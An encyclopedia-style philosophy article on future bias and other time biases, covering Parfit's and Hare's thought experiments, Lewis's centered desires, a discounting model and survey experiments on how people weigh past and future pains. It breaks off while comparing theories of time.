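# Bias toward the future and other preferences that depend on when "now" is

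## Preferences that depend on when "now" is

Time biases are preferences about when things happen to a person, not just what happens. Someone may want a painful treatment to be behind her, or want a holiday this month more than the same holiday next year. Philosophers call these preferences "biases" without assuming they are mistaken, and mainly argue about whether they are. Economists and psychologists study the closely related phenomenon of discounting, which is how much less people value a reward the longer they must wait for it. Most time biases refer to the present. "Behind her" and "this month" pick out different dates as time passes, so a person's preferences can change even though she has learned nothing new.

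Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case that later writers often discuss. A patient wakes up in hospital. He is there for an operation that is safe and always works, but he cannot have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. The operation is so painful that the staff afterwards give each patient a drug that removes the memory of the last few hours, so he does not know whether he has had it yet. The nurse knows that he is one of two patients but cannot remember which. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check, he hopes that he is the patient who had the ten-hour operation.

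The drug makes the comparison fair. With it, the patient has the same attitude to yesterday's pain as to today's, since in both cases he believes that the pain occurs and can imagine how bad it is. Without it, he might also have a painful memory of yesterday, but he could have no such memory of pain still to come. For readers who distrust the amnesia, Parfit added a version in which the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and is finished, or he suffered for two and has one more to come. Parfit would still rather have had the five hours, and he expected most people to agree.

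Parfit uses another example to answer the objection that a hope about yesterday is not a preference because nobody can act on it. A man writes to a dying friend to ask her forgiveness, and a week later he does not know whether she is still alive. He wants the letter to reach her before she dies. His wish is about the future if she is alive and about the past if she is dead, but it is plainly the same wish in either case.

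### What the patient is hoping for

Suppose that today is Wednesday, and the patient would rather have suffered for ten hours on Tuesday than suffer for one hour today. He prefers this because Tuesday is over. On Monday he would have hoped for the opposite, even though the dates and the hours of pain were the same.

Hare (2013), in *Time*, describes a preference between two possibilities with the same dated facts. Someone wakes up groggy with an aching jaw. She remembers that her dentist was due to take out her wisdom teeth on Thursday, painfully, under a weak anaesthetic. The ache may be an after-effect, in which case it is Friday, or it may come from the teeth themselves, in which case it is still Thursday and the operation is still to come. She wants it to be Friday. She already knows the date of the operation, and if the two mornings feel alike, she could not work out which day it is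 from a complete dated record of her life.

This is a problem for a standard account of desire, which holds that a person always wants some proposition to be true. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, treated a proposition as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. His example was his own work on graduate admissions. He knew that the following Wednesday evening he would sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over", words he borrowed from Arthur Prior, who had argued that such relief is not about dates. Lewis would be pleased to be located in time after the work ended. His pleasure could not be about living in a world where it ended that Wednesday, because he lived in that world all along, including the days when he was miserable.

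Lewis therefore proposed that the objects of desire are properties the person wants to have, such as being healthy or being finished with admissions. This covers every desire for a proposition to be true, because the person can be described as wanting the property of living in a world where it is true. But some desires for properties can't be described as desires for propositions. Lewis imagined two gods who know everything about their world and want exactly that world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows or much cares which he is. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want something more than before, but there would be no further proposition for him to want.

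The same man is finished with admissions at one time and not at another, so Lewis attributed the desire to a time-slice, a person as they are at one moment. He also showed that the proposal can be put in terms of centered worlds, an idea he adapted from W. V. Quine. A centered world is a world together with a marked person and a marked time. Thursday morning and Friday morning in the life of Hare's patient are two centered worlds within the same world, and she prefers one to the other. A centered preference is one whose satisfaction depends on who or when one is. Lewis allowed that a rival proposal by John Perry worked as well, and complained only that it was more complicated.

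### A model with weights

Lewis noted that decision theory barely changes if probabilities and utilities attach to centered worlds. So one can put numbers on these preferences, and the economist Robert Strotz had supplied a convenient form in 1955. As Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, sets it out, Strotz multiplied the utility at each date by a weight that depends on how far the date lies from the present. Written as a simple sum:

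V(now) = Σ w(t − now) × u(t)

Here u(t) measures how good or bad the experience at date t is, with pains as negative numbers, and w is the weight. The weight on the present, w(0), is 1. For future dates, w is a discount function, which gives the weight of a good according to its delay. Someone whose weights are all 1 cares equally about every part of her life. The main time preferences depart from that pattern in different ways.

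| Preference | What the person prefers, other things equal | Example | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future bias | Pains in the past, pleasures in the future | Hoping that an operation was yesterday | Past dates weigh less than future ones |
| Near bias | Pleasures in the near future, pains in the distant future | Moving a dental appointment from today to next week | Weights fall as the delay grows |
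| Present bias | Pleasures now, pains at any other time | Wanting a favourite meal now, not earlier or later | Every other time weighs less than now |
| Uncentered time preference | Some dates over others, whatever the date today | Minding pain more on Mondays | Weights stay as they are; the date affects u(t) |

The example about Mondays comes from *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025), in which a character called Garfield would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on a Monday. Garfield is also relieved to learn that a forgotten childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. His attitude is odd, but it stays the same as the week goes by. Wanting champagne on one's birthday, an example Callender takes from Strotz, is a more ordinary preference of this kind. By contrast, a person who in 2020 picks a small reward in 2021 over a larger one in 2022 usually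 does so because 2021 is only a year from her present, not because she is fond of that year.

Present bias is harder to place. If weights fall steadily on both sides of now, the present automatically gets the most, and many writers have treated present bias as simply the limit of near bias. But weights could also drop once, right after the present, and then stay level. A person like that would favour today over any other day and be indifferent between next week and next year. Deng, Hodroj and colleagues, in *Is present-bias a distinctive psychological kind?*, argue that the two preferences do have different psychological explanations. Economists generally use "present bias" more narrowly, for extra weight on immediate payoffs. (The vocabulary is untidy elsewhere too: Callender's names for near bias and future bias are "future discounting" and "past discounting".)

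In the operations case, if an hour of future pain has weight 1 and an hour of past pain has weight p, the long operation yesterday is worth −10p and the short one later today is worth −1. The patient therefore hopes for the long one when p is below one tenth. In the version without amnesia, he compares −5p with −2p − 1 and prefers the first when p is below one third. Hare's patient, who faces the same operation either way, hopes it is already over when p is below 1. These hopes require different strengths of future bias, so a person could have one without the others.

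Absolute future bias is the extreme case, where p is 0 and no amount of past pain outweighs even the slightest future pain. Parfit seems to have been close to this. He wrote that he regarded his own past suffering, including three terrible days in 1979, with "complete indifference". He also imagined a man called Timeless, who is as distressed to be reminded of a past month of agony as to learn of a future one, so his p is 1.

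The same arithmetic applies to near bias. Someone would accept ten hours of pain next year to avoid one hour today if she gave next year's pain less than a tenth of the weight she gave today's.

Distance from now can be measured by the calendar or by the order of events in a person's own life. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, asks the reader to imagine travelling tomorrow to the year 1350 and suffering ten hours of agony there. That pain is in the past by the calendar, but Karhu expects people to dread it just as they would any pain tomorrow. He concludes that "past" and "future" should refer to the order of events in the person's own life. His evidence is his own reaction to some invented cases, though it is hard to see what other evidence there could be, since the two orders always match in ordinary life. The choice between them therefore affects calculations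 only in cases of time travel.

### What only looks like time bias

Many preferences about when something happens come from uncertainty, changing tastes or side effects. A *pure time preference* is one that remains when these are held fixed. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, builds this into the definition of future bias, so that a future-biased person prefers a past pain *because* it is past.

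Near bias is most often confused with a response to uncertainty. A voucher for dinner in a year's time is worth less than dinner tonight if the restaurant may have closed by then. Phillips makes the same point about the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait fifteen minutes for two. Some of the children who did not wait, often cited as examples of near bias, may have doubted that the second marshmallow would come. Later research tied waiting to economic and social background.

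Tastes and circumstances change as well. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* gives the example of a dog, Annie, who wants her liver cake now because by evening it will be stale or she will be full. In the model this is a difference in u(t), and Annie's weights might all be equal.

Memory and anticipation need separate care because they are themselves experiences, with their own dates. The survey *Bias Towards the Future* points out that remembering a past pleasure can itself be a pleasure, and one that may still lie ahead. Someone who cares nothing for past pleasures could therefore prefer a splendid holiday last year to a mediocre one next month, for the sake of the memories. Dread can likewise mask near bias. Parfit imagined caring half as much about pain a year away, and facing a treatment that would hurt half as much if he waited a year. The postponed pain would count for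 a quarter as much, but he might still choose the treatment now to avoid a year of dreading it.

The wish for a life that gets better as it goes along is a harder case. Podgorski sets it aside as a preference about the shape of a life, like wanting to marry before having children. That seems right, because the wish concerns the order of events and stays the same whatever today's date is. It also does not fit the formula, which adds up experiences one at a time, regardless of their order.

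Parfit described a test for whether near bias remains once the effects of anticipation and poor imagination are removed. A volunteer must decide whether to accept a particular pain in return for a particular pleasure. He knows that a pill will make him forget the decision, so anticipation cannot matter. He imagines both experiences as vividly as he can before learning when they would happen. He is then told that the pain would come at once and the pleasure in a year, and he narrowly declines. Next he is told that the pleasure would actually come at once and the pain in a year. If he now accepts, a failure of imagination cannot be the reason. Parfit thought this change of mind likely, but he was describing a possible experiment and had only his own case as evidence.

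### The same two lives on Monday and on Wednesday

Suppose the hospital tells the patient on Monday that he will have either the ten-hour operation on Tuesday or the one-hour operation on Wednesday afternoon. Let p be one twentieth. On Monday both operations are in the future, worth −10 and −1, and he hopes for the short one. On Wednesday morning, he still doesn't know which operation he was assigned. The long one would now be over, so he values it at −0.5, while the short one would still be ahead, at −1. He now hopes he has had the long one. By Thursday both would be in the past, at −0.5 and −0.05, and he again prefers the short one.

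He has learned nothing relevant in the meantime, and each life contains the same pain it did on Monday. For any p below 1, there are a greater pain and a lesser pain that he will rank one way before both and the other way between them. Near bias need not reverse the ranking of two future experiences. Strotz proved that if the weights fall by the same proportion over every equal interval, the ranking stays the same while both experiences lie ahead.

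Whether the patient has changed his mind depends on what one takes his preferences to be about. If they rank whole lives, he has reversed himself twice. *Bias Towards the Future* reports the philosopher Brian Hedden's principle that a rational person does not change her ultimate preferences over time, and counts future-biased people as breaking it. But if the preferences rank centered worlds, he has applied the same weights on all three days. Lewis said of his admissions work that he wanted it to be over and would still want that on Wednesday, and the patient can say much the same about his pain. He still lacks a ranking of the two lives that he accepts on every day of the week. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* raises the possibility that no such ranking exists for someone like him, only the ones he makes on Monday and on Wednesday.

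## How people weigh past and future experiences, their own and other people's

Parfit and Hare described their own reactions and guessed that most other people would share them. For years the only experiment on the question was the one Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) reported in *A Wrinkle in Time*. They asked people to name a fair payment for a session of boring data entry, which some participants imagined having finished and others imagined still having to do. According to Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, people awarded themselves 60% more for future work than for past work. When they set the pay of a randomly selected local person, it made no difference whether the work was past or future.

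This study doesn't firmly show that people are future-biased about their own experiences and neutral about everyone else's, though philosophers often cited it because it seemed to. The gap between past and future work appeared only when different people judged each. People who judged both gave equal amounts, which Caruso and colleagues took as a sign that these people thought the gap irrational. Naming a price is also different from having a preference, and as Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, nobody had to say whether they would rather the work was already done.

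The gap may not exist. El Halabi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Replication*, repeated two of the original money studies very closely, including the one philosophers cite for the difference between oneself and others, and could not reproduce the gap. Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate, in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, varied the size and timing of past and future payoffs and report that the usual preference for future ones can systematically reverse.

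### Ten bad meals behind, or one ahead

Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton asked Americans about their preferences directly, in short paid online surveys. Some participants imagined being an astronaut five years into a ten-year voyage, on a ship that serves bland food every day but one. On that day it serves the astronaut's favourite meal or, in another version, the meal the astronaut most dislikes. The astronaut wakes from a dream about the meal and for a moment can't remember whether it has come yet. These participants said how far they agreed that they would prefer to learn that it came yesterday, or that it will come tomorrow. Others answered the same question about an astronaut called Freddie.

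When the choice involved a single meal, most people preferred a good meal to be in the future and a bad one to be in the past. Greene and colleagues scored 813 people's answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher scores meant more future bias. The average was 5.76 for people's own meals and 4.87 for those of another person, Freddie.

This doesn't tell us whether anyone would accept a worse life in order to have the bad part over. Someone who gives past and future meals almost the same weight could still use the date to break a tie. So the same team raised the ratio to Parfit's ten to one in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (2021). Now the astronaut had either eaten the disliked meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or would eat it once, tomorrow. The favourite meal followed the same two schedules. After dropping 220 of 522 people who skipped questions or failed an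 attention check, the team had these results:

| Meal | Future-biased answer | Opposite answer | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked, one's own | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Disliked, Freddie's | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Favourite, one's own | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Favourite, Freddie's | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

More than three in five people would rather have eaten ten bad meals in the past than have to eat one in the future. If ten such meals are ten times as bad as one, these people gave past meals less than a tenth of the weight of future ones. Only about one in eight people discounted their own past pleasures that steeply, and most preferred ten favourite meals in the past to one tomorrow.

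The result for pleasures counts against the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's 2018 claim that people assign no value at all to experiences that are merely past. For pains, a ten-to-one choice can't show whether she is right, because someone with absolute future bias and someone who gives past pain a twentieth of the weight of future pain would give the same answer. Greene and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. The average score for disliked meals, pooling one's own and Freddie's, was 5.42 when the amounts were equal and 4.91 at ten to one. For favourite meals, it fell from 5.21 to 3.19. These figures come from separate samples, and the team did not test whether the drops were statistically significant.

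A disliked meal is also much less unpleasant than surgery without an anaesthetic. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Future bias in action*, used a more severe example, in which alien abductors give their captive painful electric shocks for several days. The captive loses count. The aliens promise to repair any physical or psychological harm, and then reveal that there were two possible schedules. Either the captive has had 10,000 shocks and has one more to come, or the captive has had 10,100 and has none to come. When asked which they would hope for, 69% of participants chose the second schedule, although it contains 99 more shocks, and 26% chose the first. After 10,000 shocks, another hundred may not seem to add much, so the result doesn't establish that the majority weighed past pain at less than a hundredth of future pain.

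### A change of scale

The preference about bad meals depended on how people recorded their answers. In the meal studies described so far, participants agreed or disagreed with a statement. In *Why are people so darn past biased?*, Greene and his colleagues kept the story about a single meal but had people move a slider from strongly preferring that the meal was yesterday to strongly preferring that it will be tomorrow. Of the people who considered their favourite meal, 67.3% still wanted it tomorrow. Of those who considered the disliked meal, 69.4% now wanted it tomorrow too, and only 18.4% wanted it to have been yesterday.

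The sample was only 101 people, but a similar reversal appeared among 341 people in *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021). The proposed explanation is that the new slider looks like a timeline, so people imagine choosing where on it to put the meal. They put a bad meal in the future because they might still be able to make it less bad. For instance, an astronaut with a day's warning could save some of today's bland food.

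This can't be the whole explanation, because people also moved unpleasant events into the future when the story left them no way to intervene. The paper therefore suggests that people habitually treat future harms as ones that might be softened. But uncertain events can also turn out worse than expected, and it isn't clear why people should expect them to turn out better. The explanation came after the surprising result, and the paper concedes that something else may be responsible. A figure like 62.5% does at least describe how people answer a particular question in a particular format.

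### Children, and everyday pains

Lee and colleagues used more ordinary events and a simpler question. They asked participants whether they would rather be Annie, who had a painful injection yesterday, or Betty, who will have one tomorrow, when neither is in pain today. The adults considered injections, dental work, a free restaurant meal and a performance by their favourite comedian. The children considered injections, nasty medicine, cake and a bouncy castle. Each participant rated the events first, and the researchers dropped an answer if, for example, a child didn't mind injections.

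| Age | Wanted the pleasure ahead | Wanted the pain behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 12 of 36 | 13 of 23 |
| 7–8 | 25 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| 9–10 | 20 of 24 | 17 of 19 |
| 10–11 | 24 of 24 | 16 of 17 |
| Adults | 36 of 39 | 38 of 38 |

From the age of seven, children answered much as adults did. The youngest were close to evenly split about pain in this experiment and, if anything, preferred to have had the cake already. Across all their experiments, though, Lee and colleagues conclude that four- and five-year-olds share the adult preference about pain but want their pleasures in the past. Children of that age are still learning how events are ordered in time, and few could explain their choices; some said only that the cake was nice, or that it was yesterday.

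Earlier work that Lee and colleagues describe also suggests that asymmetries between past and future develop at different ages. Four- and five-year-olds already judged that future events felt closer than equally distant past ones. Stronger feelings about the future appeared at six or seven, and a tendency to value future events more appeared only at nine or ten.

Lee and colleagues then increased the amount of past pain or pleasure to see when people would switch. Participants aged seven and over typically gave up their bias toward the future as soon as the past contained more pain or pleasure than the future. This is hard to reconcile with the astronauts who would take ten bad meals in the past over one in the future.

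### Pain and the memory of pain

Memory may explain much of the conflict. Parfit's patients forget the operation, but the people in Lee's stories keep their memories, so some participants may have been trying to avoid the memories of a longer ordeal.

Lee and others tested Parfit's prediction in 2022 with a choice between ten painful events in the past and one in the future. According to *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025), most adults hoped for the ten past events when they would never recover their memories of them. When the memories were about to return, there was no clear preference. Parfit's prediction therefore seems to hold for the case he described, but it is less secure when the amnesia is temporary.

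Shardlow and colleagues then compared pain directly with the memory of it. Their 325 participants imagined having one of two types of an invented brain disease. One type needs an hour of agonising treatment, which the patient remembers after a night's sleep. The other needs ten hours, which the patient never remembers. Some participants imagined that both possible treatments were in the past, and others that both were in the future. Half said which news they hoped to hear, and the other half said which patient they would rather be.

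Few people wanted the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come (11 of 79 who were waiting for news and 8 of 84 who made the hypothetical choice). More wanted them when the treatment was over (33 of 81 and 22 of 81, respectively). People apparently give pain less weight, relative to the memory of it, when it is in the past than when it is in the future.

The model from the previous section shows why future bias would produce this pattern. As before, p is the weight of past pain, and m is how bad the memory is, measured in hours of future pain. If the treatment is over, the ten forgotten hours are worth −10p and the remembered hour is worth −p − m, so a person prefers the ten hours when m is greater than 9p. If the treatment is still to come, the person prefers the ten hours only when m is greater than 9. Lowering p therefore makes the ten hours easier to accept only when they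 are in the past.

The same calculation is a reason to doubt that most people are absolutely future-biased. If p were zero, anyone who minded the memory even slightly should hope for the ten hours. Yet 48 of the 81 people waiting for news about past treatment hoped for the single hour. Some of them may have wanted to keep their memory of their own lives intact, even if it was painful, which would make m zero or negative. The rest must have given past pain some weight.

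### Why people might care less about the past

One old idea is that the bias comes from a belief that time passes. On this view, people think of a future pain as approaching and a past one as receding, so they care more about the future one. (The next section discusses whether the passage of time would justify this.) A related idea is that the bias comes from a feeling that time passes, which someone could have without believing any theory about time.

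Another explanation starts from the fact that nobody can affect the past. Worrying about future pain can lead an animal to avoid it, while worrying about past pain achieves nothing, so evolution might favour creatures that worry mainly about the future. Latham and colleagues distinguish two versions of this explanation. In one, evolution built the bias in directly, and it doesn't depend on anything people believe. The researchers compare it to the human distaste for grass, which has little nutritional value for people but which they avoid because it tastes bad. In the other version, people care less about whatever they believe they can't influence, and past events are the main example.

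These explanations make different predictions about someone who could affect the past. The bias should shrink if it comes from a belief that the past can't be affected, but stay the same if it comes from a belief that time passes or from a fixed disposition.

So some participants in the electric shock study read a different ending, in which the aliens offer the captive one last shock before release. An alien will then travel back a week and report the captive's decision, and the aliens will set the number of earlier shocks to match. A captive who accepts the last shock will already have had 10,000, while one who refuses will have had 10,100, or 10,001 in a version where the total is the same either way. Half of the participants said what they would hope for or choose, and the other half said which option was better. The percentages below are for future-biased answers.

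| Question | One extra past shock or one future shock | A hundred extra past shocks or one future shock |
|---|---|---|
| Which schedule would you hope for? | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| Which schedule is better? | 83.7% | 66.3% |
| What would you choose? | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Which choice is better? | 64.9% | 40.2% |

People were less future-biased when they could affect the past (an average of 4.25 on the seven-point scale) than when they could only hope (5.07). This supports the view that the bias depends partly on what people believe they can influence. The philosopher Dale Dorsey had predicted that being able to affect the past would make little difference, and Antti Kauppinen had claimed that intuitions about active choices are neutral between past and future. Neither prediction fits the data well. With a hundred past shocks at stake, 36.7% would accept one future shock and 60% would still refuse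 it.

Much of the bias therefore remains unexplained. Participants may not have been able to fully imagine changing the past after a lifetime of being unable to. Some of the bias may also really be built in or come from beliefs about time. The last column suggests a conflict in people's judgments. Although 60% said they would refuse the final shock, only 40.2% of the people who judged the choices thought that refusing was better. Latham and colleagues suspect that some people see the case for neutrality but still feel biased toward the future. The study also lost about half of its 1,462 recruits, mostly because they failed a question that tested whether they had understood the story.

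Latham and colleagues offer a second argument against the idea that the bias comes from a belief that time passes. They argue that an event is either past or not, so a bias with this source should be all or nothing, but their participants were less biased when more past pain was at stake. This seems weaker than the argument from choice, because a person could believe that a pain matters less once it has receded into the past without believing that it no longer matters at all.

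The experiment did not test the feeling of passage. Latham and colleagues propose checking whether people who feel time's passage more strongly are also more future-biased. They also mention earlier findings that count slightly against this explanation: people without philosophical training only weakly agree that time seems to pass in the way philosophers describe.

Emotions probably play a part under several of these accounts. In Lee's study, 36 of 37 adults said that the person with the injection still to come would be unhappier now. Only 26 of 39 said that the person with a treat still to come would be happier, and some remarked that the person whose treat was past could enjoy the memory. Another suggestion is that looking forward to an event affects people more than looking back on it, so life goes better overall when pains are in the past and pleasures are in the future. *Memory, Anticipation,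 and Future Bias* tested this and concluded that it is at most part of the explanation, for some people some of the time.

### Other people's pain

Parfit thought his bias did not extend to other people, or not in the same way. He imagined being an exile who seldom gets news of his widowed mother. He knows that she is dying. Then he hears that her illness has become very painful, that drugs cannot help, and that she will suffer for months before she dies. The next day he learns that the report was wrong only about the timing, because she has already suffered for those months and is now dead.

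Parfit reported that the news about his mother would not relieve him, though he would be hugely relieved to find that pain of his own was over. The correction also means that she died earlier than he thought, which complicates the case. But he also considered a version in which she has suffered and is still alive, and said that he would then be less distressed. If she is like him, she now looks back on her ordeal with indifference, and her attitude affects his. In the original case she is dead and has no present attitude to share, so he thought that case showed his concern for her "in its purest form".

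In 2008, Hare raised a puzzle about how distance affects these preferences. He thought that people are time-neutral about the pain of someone far away but future-biased when the person is near. Greene and colleagues quote a similar example, about a friend from graduate school who lives on the other side of the world and needs a painful operation. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. From a distance, it is easy to hope for the shorter operation. But if someone flies out to sit with him before finding out which it was, and Hare is right about how people react, she will at some point start hoping for the ten-hour operation, even though the flight hasn't changed her friend's pain or its timing. It is hard to see why distance should affect what she wants for him. Hare nevertheless thought the pattern was compatible with future bias being rational.

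Most participants wanted Freddie's disliked meal to be in his past, even though he is in deep space, which is contrary to the neutrality that these philosophers expected. When the past and future amounts were equal, the bias was weaker for Freddie than for oneself. When the choice was between ten bad meals in the past and one in the future, there was no significant difference, and the share who preferred the ten past meals was higher for Freddie.

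 This matters for the argument that future bias is arbitrary because it covers only one's own experiences, which a later section takes up.

The results are less of a problem for Parfit than for philosophers who expected neutrality about other people in general. Freddie is alive and presumably glad when a bad meal is over, so Parfit's remarks about his living mother would lead us to expect some bias on Freddie's behalf. None of these surveys asked about someone who had died. A bad dinner is also very different from months of agony, and people may hesitate to wish much more suffering on someone they love, even in the past.

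Greene and colleagues suggest that participants imagine themselves in Freddie's position and report what they would want there. Freddie has a name, a job and a meal he hates, whereas Caruso's participants had almost no details to help them imagine a randomly selected stranger. If so, how easily people can simulate another person's experience would explain when they extend the bias to others, but not why they have it about themselves. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* found no effect of whether the event was the participant's own or Freddie's, as this explanation predicts. The finding supports the explanation only indirectly, because the study did not vary how much participants knew about Freddie. The contrast with the stranger also depends on one of the results that El Halabi and colleagues could not reproduce.

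### Events that nobody feels

Philosophers also expected people to be neutral between past and future events that are good or bad for them but aren't pleasures or pains. Hare imagined knowing that his wife either had just been unfaithful or was about to be, and found that he didn't care which. He felt the same about a team he hated winning the Super Bowl.

Greene and colleagues tried this with the astronaut, who is on a one-way trip and can never hear from Earth again. At some point during the voyage, either the mayor of his home town will award him a community prize or someone will release embarrassing photographs of him. The average answer about the prize was close to neutral, mostly because people disagreed. More of them preferred the prize to be in the past than had no preference. For the photographs, 51.4% wanted the release to be over and 28.2% wanted it still to come. When the slider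 looked like a timeline, the proportions roughly swapped, to 20.7% and 51.7%. Only a minority shared Hare's indifference on either scale.

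## Whether the passage of time justifies future bias

When Hare asks people why past pain should matter less than future pain, many answer that past pain is gone forever, or that future pain is still to come. He points out that they seem to be saying only that past pain is past. Their answer would be more substantial if time really passed. Some philosophers have thought that it does, and that its passage is why it makes sense to want pain to be over.

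They hold what Podgorski calls the dynamic view of time. On this view, it is a basic fact about the world that some events are past and others are present or future, and these facts keep changing. A complete list of events with their dates would leave them out. On the rival static view, time is one dimension of a four-dimensional spacetime, and events simply come before or after one another. Calling an event past is then like saying that a tree is on the left, which depends on where the speaker happens to be. Things still change, but only in the sense that a rainbow changes colour from one edge to the other. (Many philosophers call these views the A-theory and the B-theory, after two ways of ordering events that J. M. E. McTaggart distinguished in 1908.)

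The static view fits more easily with physics. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on time explains that in special relativity, whether two distant events are simultaneous can depend on the choice of reference frame. If no frame is special, there is no fact about what is happening everywhere now, and so no single division between past and future. Defenders of the dynamic view can reply that the experiments don't rule out a special frame. Anyone who justifies future bias by the passage of time must also take a side in this dispute.

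### Relief that something is over

The best-known argument connecting relief with the passage of time goes back to Arthur Prior's *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959). Prior was criticising the philosopher N. L. Wilson, who thought that a tensed statement was short for a tenseless one with a date. Wilson would replace "the leaf was green" with something like "the leaf is green in August 1955", which never stops being true. Prior replied that half the time he didn't know the date, yet he could say "Thank goodness that's over!" and people understood him. He did not mean he was thankful that the thing ended on 15 June 1954, even if he was speaking on that day, or that it ended at the same time as his remark. He asked, "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?"

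Later writers turned this into an argument about time itself. Applied to a patient, it goes roughly like this:

1. After a painful operation, the patient is relieved that it is over, and her relief is reasonable.
2. She isn't relieved about a date. On Monday she may already know that the operation will end at noon on Thursday, and feel no relief. On Thursday evening she may feel relieved without knowing what day it is.
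3. She isn't relieved that the operation ends before some particular thought or remark of hers, which she could also have known in advance.
4. So only a tensed statement can express what she is relieved about.
5. Relief is reasonable only if what it is about is a fact.
6. So it is a fact that the operation is over, in addition to all the facts about dates and the order of events.

Prior's article supports the first four steps. The last two are a reconstruction, but he would probably have welcomed the conclusion because he thought that facts themselves have tenses. For example, he wrote that it is a present fact, not a timeless one, that there are still facts about Napoleon.

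In *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias*, Miller (2021) names D. H. Mellor and Murray MacBeath as Prior's most famous critics. In the early 1980s, they accepted that no statement about dates means the same as "it's over", but denied that this reveals a further kind of fact. If the patient says on Friday that the operation is over, her statement is true because she makes it after the operation. Similarly, "it's raining here" is true because of where someone says it, and nobody concludes that one place in the universe is objectively "here".

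Mellor first suggested that relief is just a feeling that is appropriate after something painful. MacBeath objected that the patient is plainly relieved about something. He argued that her belief that the operation is over produces her relief, and that she would feel just as relieved if the belief were mistaken. The belief has a tensed content, but it can be true simply because she holds it after the operation. Lewis's account of centered desires offers one way to describe this content, since the patient can believe that she has the property of being later than her operation. Mellor and many other defenders of the static view came to accept MacBeath's improvement.

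Prior's defenders answer that this misses the connection between an emotion and the fact that makes it reasonable. Grief is reasonable because somebody has died, and misplaced if nobody has, even when the mistake is understandable. They argue that the patient's relief can't be reasonable because the operation ends at noon on Thursday, since she already knew that on Monday, when relief would have been premature. Static theorists can say that relief is reasonable whenever it follows a painful experience. But the patient would say she is relieved because the operation is over, and on the static view there is no separate fact that it is over.

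This answer assumes that a fact must justify the same emotions however a person thinks of it, and in some cases that seems false. John Perry described a professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up to go only when he realises that it is noon *now*. His new belief gives him a reason to move. Similarly, one of Lewis's two gods might know every fact about his world and still find out that he was the one on the tallest mountain. If this discovery required a further fact about the world, it would be an irreducible fact about which god is "me", and few philosophers accept facts like that. A believer in tensed facts can say that time is different, but relief alone doesn't show that it is.

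Static theorists still need to explain why people feel relieved after a pain and not before it. Maclaurin and Dyke (2002), in *'Thank goodness that's over'*, argue that the debate has focused too much on what relief is about, and that static theorists have other questions to answer. Their explanation is evolutionary, like the one in the previous section, and could account for the feeling without showing that anyone ought to have it.

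### Why care whether a pain is past?

Suppose that Prior's defenders are right and there are tensed facts. The patient then has a fact to be relieved about. It doesn't follow that she should give a pain less weight once it is past. People feel relief about past pains and dread about future ones, but Miller sees no obvious reason why an event should matter less when someone is relieved about it than when she dreads it. Parfit's character Timeless, who minds past agony as much as future agony, could believe in the passage of time without contradicting himself. (Whether believing in passage *causes* the bias, which the experiments in the previous section bear on, is another matter.)

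Hare also reads Prior as suggesting that the preference makes no sense if the static view is true. On that view, to want a pain to be past is only to want to be later than it. Hare compares this to a soldier in a row on a parade ground who, knowing that one of the soldiers has toothache, wants to be south of the pain. That would be an arbitrary preference. Time differs from space in several ways, such as the direction of causation, but Hare doubts that any of these gives people a reason to want their pains to be in the past.

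Someone who is sure of the static view could take the soldier as a reason to distrust future bias, while someone who is sure that future bias is reasonable could take him as a reason to reject the static view. But the second inference works only if the dynamic view makes future bias less arbitrary, and Hare points out that the same doubt arises again. Even if a pain can be past, and not just earlier than something else, it is unclear why anyone should care whether it is past.

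Hare offers a possible answer on Prior's behalf. People care how intense a pain is, and they couldn't persuade an otherwise rational alien to care if it didn't already. This doesn't bother anyone, because intensity is a feature of the pain itself. Perhaps being past is also something people may care about without an argument, if it isn't merely a relation between the pain and themselves. Hare finds this idea attractive, but it depends on the doubtful claim that people need a special justification for caring about relations. Parents care more about a pain because it is their own child's, which is a relation, and as Podgorski says, their extra concern doesn't seem irrational.

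### Which pains exist

On many dynamic theories, past, present and future events also differ in whether they exist. This could be a better reason for caring about them differently. In the wide sense of "exist" used here, something can exist without being present, much as Australia exists without being nearby.

| View | Past pains | Present pains | Future pains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static view | Exist | Exist | Exist |
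| Presentism | Don't exist | Exist | Don't exist |
| Moving spotlight | Exist | Exist, and are objectively present | Exist |
| Growing block | Exist | Exist | Don't exist |
| Shrinking block | Don't exist | Exist | Exist |

Presentism might explain why someone would prefer a past pain to a present one, since the past pain would no longer be real. But it can't explain why she would prefer a past pain to a future one, because neither would be real. On the moving spotlight view, moments become present one after another, as if a beam of light were travelling along the series of events. This view has the same difficulty, because yesterday's pain and tomorrow's both exist and both are outside the beam.

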